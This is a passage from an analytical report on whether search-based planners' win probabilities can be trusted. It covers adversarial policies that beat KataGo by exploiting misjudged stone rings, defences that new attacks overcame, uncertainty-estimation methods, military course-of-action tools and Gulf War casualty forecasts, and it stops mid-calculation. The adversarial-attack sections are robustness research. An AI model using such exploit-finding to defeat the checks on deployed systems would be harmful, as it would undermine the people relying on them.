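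The fully trained adversary's traps take longer to close. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture in 25 games for each adversary. The average was 6.4 moves for the weaker adversary and 8.4 for the fully trained one, which played against KataGo searching 10 million visits per move. In five more positions, all from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion visits. Comparing a short search with a very long one would not have revealed these errors.

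This fits the convergence theorem in the theory section, in which more simulations cannot remove an error in the value function unless the search reaches the end of the game. In the cyclic attack, the search only needs to reach the capture to correct the error. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the search tends to spend few visits on the moves that lead there.

### Defences and the attacks that beat them

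In December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, which won 5.9% of games against a May 2023 network when KataGo didn't search and none of 400 when it did. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits, again by capturing rings.

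Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions. The second was nine rounds of their own training, in each of which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

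| Defended program | New attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 visits | 81% |
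| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for moves that the rule makes illegal. Unlike the strongest ring attacks, the gift attack becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more.

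Training on known attacks protects against those attacks. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary, and the long-ring attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But this protection didn't carry over well to rings of a different shape, even though a human player would hardly notice the difference. Finding a new attack also took much less computing than training the defended network. The adversary that won 42% of its games took 26% as much, and the long-ring adversary took less than 5%.

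The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore such positions. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an adversary tries to exploit it.

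These results are win rates, and a program can lose less often while its estimates remain badly wrong. KataGo's May 2024 network won 44% of its games against the larger-ring attack. If it also estimates its chance of winning at above 90% after a weak opening, as the older network did, that estimate is more than 45 points too high. A calibration test of the defences would record the estimates at fixed points in these games and compare them with the outcomes.

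### Disagreement between networks

Several methods aim to flag unreliable value estimates rather than correct them. The simplest is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. The networks should agree on familiar positions, where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread in their estimates is a warning. If five networks give 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.30, the average is 0.72, but the standard deviation of about 0.24 is large enough that the position needs a closer look.

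An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If five networks train on the same self-play games and all wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, they might all output a 99% win probability, with no spread to flag the error.

The attacks on Go programs give some idea of how often different programs make the same errors. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It won 2.5% against the transformer at 512 visits. A novice-level player should win none of these games, so the programs must share part of KataGo's weakness. But the rates are far below the 97% against KataGo, so the programs evidently don't misjudge exactly the same positions. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against newer KataGo networks, its win rate against the older one fell from 97% to 56%. Different programs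 in an ensemble might therefore disagree often enough to give a useful warning, at least until someone trains an adversary against the whole ensemble.

A network with different training data may be a better check. In the passing games, KataGo and the adversary each estimated its own chance of winning at about 99%, so comparing the two would have exposed the problem immediately. The adversary had trained on the kind of position missing from KataGo's training data. Developers could check a planner's estimates against such a network, but they would first have to find the weakness and train an opponent to exploit it.

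Ensembles also help programs explore. Bootstrapped DQN, a learning method without search, tries actions on which its ensemble disagrees. Oren and colleagues included it in a comparison on Deep Sea, a task where a reward lies at the end of a single long route. As the task got larger, the number of attempts it needed grew far more slowly than it would with random exploration. This shows that disagreement can help identify what a program hasn't explored, but it doesn't show how large the error is when the spread is 0.24.

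### KataGo's prediction of its own error

KataGo's network also learns to estimate how reliable its evaluation of a position is, by predicting how far that evaluation will differ from the search's evaluations over the next few moves. The search then gives less weight to positions with a large predicted error. In an ordinary fight that will be settled within a few moves, the predicted error should be large, so the search relies more on positions where the fight is over.

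David Wu added KataGo's prediction of how much its evaluation will change over the next few moves to make the program stronger, so playing strength is the natural test of it. The prediction can fail to flag unfamiliar positions. In the cyclic games, KataGo's estimated win probability stayed above 99%, so even a perfect prediction of the change would have been close to zero until just before the capture. The prediction also comes from a network trained on self-play, and can be wrong in the same unfamiliar positions as the value estimate.

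A better test would compare the predicted errors with the final results of games, separately for ordinary positions and positions with rings. If the predicted error is no larger for positions with rings, a low predicted error gives users no reassurance about them.

### Carrying uncertainty up the search tree

A planner that estimates its uncertainty about each position must still combine thousands of these estimates into one for the whole plan. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this during the search. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data rather than from chance events such as dice rolls.

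The method carries a variance back to the root along with each value. Suppose one simulation goes $T$ steps from the root before the network evaluates the position it has reached. If the separate errors are independent, the variance of the result is

$$\text{Var}[\nu] = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\text{Var}[\hat{R}_j] + \gamma^{2T}\,\text{Var}[\hat{V}(s_T)],$$

where $\hat{R}_j$ is the learned estimate of the reward at step $j$, $\hat{V}(s_T)$ is the network's value for the last position, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Go has no rewards before the end and no discounting, so only the variance of the last position's value remains.

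For a move with $N$ simulations, the search averages their standard deviations:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\text{Var}[\nu_i]}.$$

The method's uncertainty estimate is cautious because it allows for all the errors being in the same direction. If 100 evaluations each have a standard deviation of 0.20, the method gives 0.20 for their average, while treating the errors as independent would give 0.02. The cautious figure is better for a Go search in which every position contains the same misjudged ring of stones.

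The uncertainty of an individual position has to be estimated another way. Oren and colleagues measure how new a position is, either by counting earlier visits to it or by using a network whose errors are larger on unfamiliar inputs. They also train a network to estimate how uncertain the long-run value is. Since this network may also be unreliable outside its training data, they use the novelty measure as a safeguard for unfamiliar positions.

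The search then ranks moves by $Q + \beta\sigma$ plus the usual exploration term. A positive $\beta$ favors uncertain moves, which helps a program learn. A negative $\beta$ would penalize them, which is closer to what a cautious planner needs. Oren and colleagues propose a negative $\beta$ for learning from fixed data, but their experiments are about exploration.

In one experiment, AlphaZero had to write short programs in a language with a single instruction, and was rewarded only for a correct program. The shortest known solution to the harder of two tasks is one of about 16 million possible sequences. Averaged over 15 runs, AlphaZero with the new method found correct programs after far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. The new method also succeeded in Deep Sea, where ordinary AlphaZero failed in nearly every run. It learned faster than a version that used the same kind of uncertainty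 estimate but didn't carry it through the search.

That last comparison is indirect evidence that the search improves the uncertainty estimates. It doesn't show that they are calibrated, because nobody compared an estimated uncertainty of, say, 0.20 with the errors that followed. The theoretical guarantee doesn't show this either. Under its assumptions, the true value of the best policy stays below the estimate plus $\sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, that means adding about 4.5 standard deviations. With an estimate of 0.82 and $\sigma = 0.20$, the upper limit is 1.71, which is useless for a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. Even with $\sigma = 0.02$, the limit is 0.91.

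The definition of "new" also mattered in the programming task, where the method worked much better when it counted only the programs' inputs and outputs than when it counted complete states. In Go, almost every exact board after the opening is new, so a useful measure would have to treat most new boards as familiar but recognise a ring as unusual. KataGo's developers didn't know that rings mattered until someone exploited them.

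### Planning when the environment has changed

A planner can also meet unfamiliar positions without an adversary, if the world has changed since its training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied this in 8×8 grid mazes with two walls and a gap in each wall. After the program had learned to get from one corner to the opposite one, they moved the gaps. They gave the search the correct new map, so only the network was out of date.

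Ordinary AlphaZero did badly, especially when both gaps moved to the other side. The network still gives a high value to the square in front of a gap that is now closed. Walking into the wall leaves the program on the same square, and the only penalty is a little discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a simulated path that hits the wall 14 times still keeps about half its original value. A win probability is not discounted, so it would not fall however many times the program walked into the wall.

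Extra-Deep Planning makes three changes to the search. It drops the exploration bonus, so the search goes deeper along the most promising path. It keeps the useful part of the search tree after each real step instead of starting again. It also blocks any path that revisits a square. Together, the changes produced nearly optimal routes in all the test mazes, even with small searches. Blocking loops mattered most. Without it, performance in the two hardest tests fell almost to zero, and in one of them even a search of 512 positions failed to get round the wall.

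Tamassia and Böhmer scored the programs on whether and how quickly they reached the goal, so their results show better play but don't test calibration. The method also gives no warning that the network is out of date. It might find the right route and still report a value that includes many of the network's old errors.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to games like Go. The mazes are deterministic, single-player and fully visible to the program. Go's rules already prevent most repetition, so blocking loops would change little. Dropping the exploration bonus might even make the program more vulnerable to the cyclic attack, because the search would concentrate on the moves that the mistaken value function scores highest. A military planner may not have the correct new map.

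### Calibration under distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a system's inputs differ from its training data. Researchers have measured its effect on calibration mostly in classifiers, which don't search. The standard early benchmark is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019). It compared several methods of estimating uncertainty, in part by testing them on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and similar distortions.

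With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the images became more damaged. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images worked well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones. Ensembles held up best on most measures, though their calibration also got worse. For a planner, this means a good reliability diagram from familiar cases is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. The cricket models had the same problem when scoring rates rose.

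Ensembles may lose some of the advantage they have on noisy images when they face an intelligent opponent, such as an enemy in war, who looks for a model's weak points. The games in which KataGo passed too early show how bad the result can be, though KataGo played them without search.

The language models in *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), by contrast, don't run a tree search. They played a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's hidden king was. The main model captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the king, and only one of them was. Four other configurations were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only eight to 24 of them. The king's location was very hard to predict against this opponent,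 and no method that Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probability to every piece. The main model's Brier score for its captures was 0.14, while equal probabilities would have scored 0.02.

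## Military planning tools and the record of combat forecasts

Military planners have much less data to check their estimates against than Go programmers, who can replay a position many times, or sports forecasters, who get thousands of results a season. Defence laboratories, staff colleges and companies have published tools that propose and rank courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. But there appears to be no public study that compares the odds given by a search-based military planning tool with outcomes in war, exercises or simulations, though classified studies may exist. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security and commercial secrecy limit public evaluations of complete systems.

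The published tools at least show what their numbers measure. Such planners depend on combat models, which have a longer record that includes forecasts analysts made before the 1991 Gulf War.

### A 91% win rate in one simulator

Red Force Response is a British tool that looks for ways an enemy could defeat a plan. The consultancy Frazer-Nash built it for a Defence Science and Technology Laboratory project. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues, presents the tool. By military convention, Blue is the planner's own side and Red is the enemy.

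In the main scenario, Blue tanks advance on two bridges under the protection of air defences, and Red has to destroy all the tanks before they capture the bridges. A neural network learned to play Red using a standard reinforcement learning method that has no search tree. After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of 200 evaluation campaigns. This is a win rate inside the simulator, which Chance and colleagues call a "win probability" but did not check against anything outside the simulator.

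With 200 campaigns, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. The interval covers sampling error but not model error. The simulator uses generic weapons and leaves out morale, fatigue, experience and fuel. Chance and colleagues intend it for use alongside a more detailed simulator.

The 91% also depends on who plays Red. When Red followed a human-written plan in the same scenario, it won only 27% of the time. A real enemy with the same forces might not fight like the trained network, and Chance and colleagues concede that a real commander might find the risks it takes unacceptable.

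Only Red learned, so the setup resembles the attacks on KataGo, in which an adversary trained against one fixed opponent. A real Red force can't rehearse thousands of times against Blue's actual plan, and a real Blue force would react to what Red did. In a second scenario, Red defended a coastal area while Blue followed a fixed course of action. Red won 85% of 500 campaigns in that scenario, which was run in a commercial simulator with weapons modelled closely on real ones.

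The tool can still serve its main purpose, which is to show Blue's planners a threat they may have missed. A Red plan that wins often in a simulator is worth examining even if nobody knows how often it would win in reality. But the evaluation can't show calibration even within the simulator, because all 200 campaigns start from the same scenario and so would supply only one point on a reliability diagram. A proper test would need many scenarios, with a win probability stated for each before its campaigns began.

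### Scores that are not odds

Many planners report no probability. For example, AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute, is meant to suggest plans to small-unit leaders within six hours. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) tested the program on a squad of about ten soldiers that had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. The program earned 5 points for destroying the squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. It lost points for casualties, collisions and moving away.

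Corbett trained five versions:

| Version | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The three versions with the highest rewards killed no enemies, and the only version that killed any had one of the lowest rewards. The baseline's reward stabilized after nearly four hours of training, but its squad never met the victory condition.

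Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a plan that was only locally best. Another possible explanation is that, under the reward scheme, approaching slowly and never attacking could earn about as many points as winning. An episode lasts up to 5,000 steps, so if the program makes a decision at every step, it can collect up to 10 points just by approaching the enemy. Destroying the squad earns 5 points plus about 4.5 for the individual kills, and ends the episode.

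A value function trained on these rewards could predict them almost perfectly without estimating the chance of success. Corbett does not present the reward as a probability. The next version may start from the leader's own plan and try to improve it, but Corbett has not yet tested this.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish planning program that ranks plans by the strength each side has left. The program searches for the best way to place a battalion's platoons in 14 boxes that cover a battle area near Norrtälje. Ten different platoons can occupy the boxes in about 290 billion ways. The program starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities, changes or combines the better ones, and needs to simulate only about 4,500 placements.

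The program looks up the expected losses for each fight in tables from a US Army school, and removes a unit when its strength falls below 30% of the original level. The tables give one figure for each kind of fight, not a range of possible results, so the program produces no success probability to check for calibration. Analysts could still compare its predicted losses with those in real battles or exercises.

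Some of the simulation's assumptions probably favour Blue. Red's platoons follow fixed routes, which the developers took from a 2003 demonstration that involved no combat. After Blue wins a fight, the program tries many new positions for the surviving platoons and keeps the moves that turn out best. Blue's moves therefore depend on Red's future movements, which a real battalion would not know. The simulation also leaves out terrain and weather.

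In *Intelligent wargaming approach to increase course of action effectiveness in military operations*, Yuksek, Guner and Karali (2023) describe a wargaming tool from Cranfield University. The tool rates each plan by operational success and by how many of its assets survive, both measured within its own wargame. They demonstrate the method on several example engagements, but in their summary, they mention no comparison with real operations and no calibration test.

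### When the enemy chooses its reply

A success rate can fall once Red is free to pick a better response. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra and Kanhai (2026) built a benchmark of 50 artificial scenarios. Blue won 92% of them at first, but only 82% when Red drew eight possible replies and used the best one.

If each scenario counts once, Blue's wins fell from 46 to 41. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the winner may have changed in as few as five scenarios. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. Vidra and Kanhai, who work for an AI company, call their evidence preliminary. Still, drawing more than eight replies could only help Red find a better one, so the 82% estimate may also be too high against a capable enemy.

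The benchmark also measures Blue's average advantage, which fell only from 0.516 to 0.485. A more elaborate planner, in which several AI agents propose and criticise plans, raised the advantage to 0.509, but Blue's win rate was still 82%. An average score can evidently change without a matching change in the chance of winning, so a planner can't simply rescale one to get the other.

The Korean design by Park and colleagues would predict the enemy's most likely course of action, simulate several friendly plans against it, give each plan a probability of success, and recommend the plan with the highest. It is a proposal, so there are no probabilities to check yet, but the method already raises several problems.

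The probability applies to a single enemy plan. If the friendly plan does worse against other enemy plans, the estimate will be too high, as in the earlier example of the enemy reserve. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate then adds further upward bias, known as the optimiser's curse.

The design also uses a generative model to estimate where undetected enemy units are, based on the enemy's doctrine, the terrain and the units already detected. If the enemy departs from its doctrine, every simulation starts from the same wrong map, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

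Park and colleagues suggest training the wargame model partly on plans that officers judged to be best. A model can learn what officers prefer from such plans, but it can learn how often the plans succeed only if the data include results. They also propose using historical combat data, which could supply some results, though probably for few operations similar to the one being planned.

### A staff exercise with a language model

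On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model to run a wargame set in the Indo-Pacific. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students at the college, reports that two groups completed nine turns in under three hours. Groups working by hand completed at most two turns in the same time.

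The officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet, and the model described the results, including losses on both sides. In each turn, the groups ran hundreds of what the article calls "monte carlo" iterations, which produced a spread of outcomes. The article gives the example of an average loss of 25% of Blue's surface ships per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5%.

These estimates were produced within the exercise and have not been tested as forecasts of a war. They may not even be simulation results in the usual sense. The article lists five components of the system, including the language model, a map grid and the spreadsheet, but no separate combat simulator that would draw random results. If the language model wrote the spread of outcomes itself, hundreds of iterations would not be hundreds of independent trials, and the standard deviation would have no clear meaning.

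Even with proper random draws, the results would depend on the developers' tables of missile effects. In these tables, a missile has a 10% to 38% chance of destroying its target, depending on whether the target is hard or soft. Four independent missiles would destroy a target 34% of the time at the low end and 85% at the high end. A mistake about the kind of target could therefore change the result by far more than the stated spread.

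The officers' corrections suggest that the model was too optimistic about Blue. They revised loss estimates that looked too low, and they made enemy missiles more lethal when the model underestimated the size of enemy salvoes. According to the article, earlier versions without the same safeguards sometimes had an unacceptable bias towards Blue. But the officers judged the estimates by their own experience and the system's tables, so they could not detect an error in the tables.

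The article describes the method as validated against joint doctrine. Agreement with doctrine is a reasonable requirement for a staff exercise, but doctrine does not record how often plans succeed. The model also had to attach confidence labels to its output, such as "High" for 75% to 100%. The college could test these labels by using the same system to predict the results of live exercises and checking whether at least 75% of the statements labeled "High" prove correct.

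### How sponsors judge these tools

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, named its SCEPTER programme partly after chess engines. Three contractors are trying different ways to search through possible military operations. Aaron Kofford, the programme's manager, told Breaking Defense that planning experts would look at the outputs and judge whether they were useful. Experts can spot an absurd plan, but they can't tell by looking at a plan whether its estimated 80% chance of winning should have been 60%.

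Detailed military simulators are too slow to run millions of times, so the contractor BAE Systems trains a fast imitation on their output. Human experts decide which details the imitation may leave out. The imitation adds a source of error to the company's estimates, which already include sampling error and the differences between the detailed simulator and the world. Developers can measure the added error by running the imitation and the simulator on the same plans.

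Another US research call, republished by G2Xchange, seeks a planner that learns by self-play and beats plans by human experts. Its "paramount evaluation criterion" is the ability to defeat experienced red teams, the officers who play the enemy. This is a more demanding test of strength than playing a scripted enemy, but it doesn't test calibration, because a planner can win while misstating its odds, as game engines do. The evaluators could test both with little extra work by recording the planner's odds before each game.

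*Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes designs for aids that would predict the success of different courses of action during naval operations. The designs are conceptual, so there are no predictions to score.

### Checks on the combat models themselves

Criticism of how the US military checks its combat models goes back decades. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, examined three Army simulations that helped assess air defence weapons (GAO, 1987). Carmonette and ADAGE supported decisions about an anti-aircraft gun, and COMO III supported decisions about the Stinger missile.

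GAO assessed each simulation on 14 factors, including its input data, its mathematics and its agreement with reality, and found evidence of credibility on only a few. The main weakness in all three was how little anyone had done to compare the results with field tests, historical data or other models. Because so little of this evidence existed, the assessment doesn't show how large the errors were.

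GAO did find that ADAGE's results could be biased because the model calculated losses only at the end of each period of battle. Suppose 100 guns each destroy one target every ten hours, and the enemy destroys ten guns an hour. Over five hours, an average of 75 guns are firing, and they destroy about 37 targets. A model that assumes all 100 guns fire until the end of the period would count 50, a third too many.

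The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendations, one of which was to adopt guidance on validating simulations and consider requiring a statement about validation with every set of results. GAO did not claim that its three cases represented all military simulations. The report is also nearly 40 years old, so it can't show how well developers check today's models.

A historical battle is a weaker test of a model if the modellers already know the result. Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 800 Red ones for a day, and Blue loses 80 and Red 200. A model with one loss rate for each side can reproduce this exactly if each Red soldier is assumed to cause 0.1 Blue losses and each Blue soldier 0.2 Red losses. Because the model has two adjustable numbers and only two results to match, it is guaranteed to fit, and the fit is no evidence that it can predict the next battle. The tables in the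 Swedish planner come from manuals based on historical experience, so agreement with the battles behind them would likewise be weak evidence of the planner's accuracy.

A stricter test would be to set the model's parameters using some battles and then predict others. Analysts can also look at the pattern of losses instead of the total. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, a study of losses in real battles, presents such patterns as a way to evaluate simulations and estimate casualties. The strictest test is a forecast published before the fighting starts.

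### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Several such forecasts exist for the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016), the military historian Trevor Dupuy presented his to Congress on 13 December 1990. The air campaign had not begun, so he could not have adjusted the numbers to fit the result.

Dupuy's firm overestimated US casualties in its December forecast for the Gulf War. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the official US losses as 148 killed in action and 467 wounded. The firm had put a margin of 50% either way around its estimates, and actual casualties fell below the lowest of these ranges, so even its lowest central estimate was more than twice the real figure. After the air campaign had started but before the ground war, Dupuy said publicly that the estimates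 were probably too high. This was a sensible update, but the method should be judged by the December forecast.

Joshua Epstein, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, used a computer model of the war. It projected at least 1,049 American deaths in the best case, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported just after the fighting ended. The size of the error depends on which deaths count:

| Deaths counted | US deaths | Epstein's minimum as a multiple |
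|---|---|---|
| Ground war only, early count | 79 | 13 |
| Killed in action, whole war | 148 | 7 |
| Killed in action and non-hostile deaths | 383 | 2.7 |

The forecast was too high on any of these counts, but by a factor of 13 on one and 2.7 on another. Published counts of the wounded vary too. A June report in the Los Angeles Times (1991) gives 357, about a quarter fewer than the Dupuy Institute's 467. Anyone who wants to score a forecast fairly has to define the outcome beforehand.

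Epstein told the newspaper that the Iraqis had not resisted. If so, much of the error came from a wrong assumption about the opponent, and more runs of the model could not have corrected it. The best case was also not a true lower limit, since it apparently didn't allow for an enemy that barely fought.

The models may also have been poorly suited to the war. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* explains that many scholars relied on models and data built to assess a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Virtually all their casualty estimates were too high, but they correctly predicted that the war would be short and decisive, with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

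Official forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War were no better than the scholars' forecasts. According to Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, several outside experts expected US losses in the thousands, and the Pentagon expected even more deaths. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Anderson, an Army officer, finds that planners at Third Army, the headquarters for US ground forces, also greatly overestimated casualties and the length of the war. Anderson blames the doctrine they used and argues that Dupuy's historical data gave much better forecasts.

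That may be right, but one war is weak evidence for it. When many people forecast the same event, one of them will come closest even if all the methods are equally good. The forecasters also weren't independent. Reports of the government's estimates prompted the public analysts to offer their own, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). Like win probabilities from a single match, all these forecasts share one outcome, so their shared overestimate of losses can't establish a general tendency.

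The officials' and analysts' calibration also can't be measured from this record, because their casualty estimates came without probabilities. Dupuy's ranges are closer to a testable claim. If his firm had said, for example, that the true figure would fall inside its ranges 80% of the time, the Gulf War would have counted as one miss, but a fair judgment of the firm's calibration would have required forecasts of dozens more wars.

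The Dupuy Institute claims to have correctly predicted casualty rates in the Gulf War, the 1995 intervention in Bosnia and the insurgency in Iraq. The Gulf War claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2016 assessment, unless "correctly" means closer than other forecasts. Even three correct predictions would be weak evidence, because a forecaster who is right half the time has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and an organisation can choose which forecasts to mention.

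### Why the record is still so short

The Gulf War errors did not lead to a standard method for estimating casualties. In an undated post, The Dupuy Institute says that the US Army has no approved tool or formal method for this, and that the Defense Department has made only modest efforts since 1991 to understand combat losses better. The institute has an interest in the matter because it works on such estimates.

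Poor record-keeping makes a calibration study harder. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that the Defense Department stores information about wargames in systems that don't share data, and that none of the five military services has standard qualifications for the people who run them. To compare a planner's stated odds with results, an analyst would have to collect both from many separate exercises.

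Measuring a success rate near 80% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 independent operations that the planner gave about an 80% chance of success. That is a modest sample by the standards of sport, but a single planner is unlikely to accumulate that many operations in war. Live exercises against a free-thinking opponent could provide some of them, if someone records the odds and defines success before each exercise.

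## How far a commander can trust the stated odds

Suppose a planner recommends an attack and gives it a 90% chance of success. No public record shows how often such plans succeed, so the commander has to judge the figure by what researchers know about similar systems. Game programs can be almost certain of winning a position that they go on to lose, and they are most prone to this in positions unlike their training data. The argument for distrusting a military planner extends this finding to war in four steps:

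1. War differs from the simulator in which the planner learned, so real operations will include unfamiliar positions.
2. The search picks out plans with high estimates, including those that are high by mistake.
3. The enemy gains by steering events towards positions that the planner misjudges.
4. Few wars exist to check the odds against, so large errors can go unnoticed.

### Which steps rest on evidence

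There is good evidence that war differs from the simulator. Developers leave out things they know matter, such as morale and fatigue, and they can't test everything they include. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), test teams can validate a simulation with live data from a small part of the conditions it covers, but the available methods don't work for conditions without live data, where the system may behave very differently.

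The claim that a planner will be too sure of winning in unfamiliar positions rests on an analogy with games, which doesn't yet show that it will be overconfident in war. The Department of Defense warns that extreme errors are not unusual when a machine-learning model gets inputs far from its training data, but such errors could make a planner either too confident or not confident enough. The forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War were badly wrong about an unfamiliar enemy, and they overestimated casualties.

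When a planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, is a mathematical result, so it applies to military planners as much as to game programs. Nobody has measured how large it is for a military planner.

An enemy also has an incentive to find a planner's weak spots. The Department of Defense lists enemy responses to friendly tactics among the reasons a model's performance gets worse over time. An enemy may not be able to find these weak spots, though. The researchers who beat KataGo practised against a copy of it, and an enemy probably wouldn't have a copy of the planner. But an enemy may not need one, because surprise and deception are meant to create situations the other side hasn't prepared for, and these are probably rare in the planner's training data as well.

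The stated odds may be right, but with so few wars to check them against, a commander can't assume that someone would have noticed if they were wrong.

The argument therefore gives a commander reason to expect the stated odds to be too high, but not a way to estimate by how much. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* describes transferring AI's success in games to real operations as a challenge, and the same caution should apply to assuming that its failures in games will transfer.

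### Discounting a 90% chance

A commander can turn this distrust into a number. Suppose that plans rated at 90% succeed 90% of the time in familiar situations but only 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If $u$ is the chance that the present situation is unfamiliar, the plan's chance of success is

$$P = (1-u)\times 0.90 + u \times 0.50.$$

When $u$ is one half, $P = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$, so the commander should act as if the plan had a 70% chance.

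The discount matters when it lowers the chance of success below the level at which attacking is worthwhile. Suppose that, compared with not attacking, a successful attack gains 1 unit and a failed one loses 4. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. At 90%, an attack gains $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ units on average, and at 70% it loses 0.5. With these stakes, the commander should attack only if $u$ is below one quarter.

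The commander needs $u$ to be the share of plans rated at 90% that lead to unfamiliar situations. Selecting plans by their rating can make this share much larger than the share among operations in general, so using the general share can set $u$ too low. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans, of which 200 lead to unfamiliar situations. It gives 90% to 80 of the 800 familiar plans and, because its errors are larger on unfamiliar plans, to 80 of those 200. Half of the plans rated at 90% are then unfamiliar, compared with a fifth of all the plans.

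The 50% is also a guess, and KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack suggest that it may be too high. If plans rated at 90% succeeded only 10% of the time in unfamiliar situations, the discounted figure would be 50%.

Learning whether the situation is familiar can be worth more than averaging over both possibilities. With the stakes above, a commander who had to decide at 70% would stay put and gain nothing. One who first learned whether the situation was familiar would attack only if it was, gaining an average of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ units. That is a reason to delay for reconnaissance, for example to look for an enemy reserve that the simulation leaves out.

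### Checking the odds during execution

Once an operation begins, its early results give the commander some evidence of how well calibrated the planner is. Suppose the planner divides the operation into milestones, such as crossing a river by noon, and gives each one a 90% chance. The commander compares two hypotheses. Either the planner is calibrated and each milestone really has a 90% chance, or it is overconfident and the real chance is 60%. For now, assume the milestones are independent.

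The commander weighs each result by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. A miss has a 40% chance if the planner is overconfident and a 10% chance if it is calibrated, so it favours overconfidence by 4 to 1. A hit has a 90% chance if the planner is calibrated and a 60% chance if it is overconfident, so it favours calibration by 1.5 to 1. These ratios multiply. After $m$ misses and $h$ hits, the evidence for overconfidence is

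$$R = \frac{4^m}{1.5^h}.$$

Six hits and four misses favor overconfidence by $256/11.4$, or about 22 to 1. Eleven hits and one miss favor calibration by about the same ratio. A commander who began with no preference between the two hypotheses should be about 95% sure of the favored one once the evidence reaches 20 to 1.

To find how many milestones this takes, it helps to use logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the planner is overconfident, each milestone adds on average

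$$0.4\ln 4 - 0.6\ln 1.5 = 0.311$$

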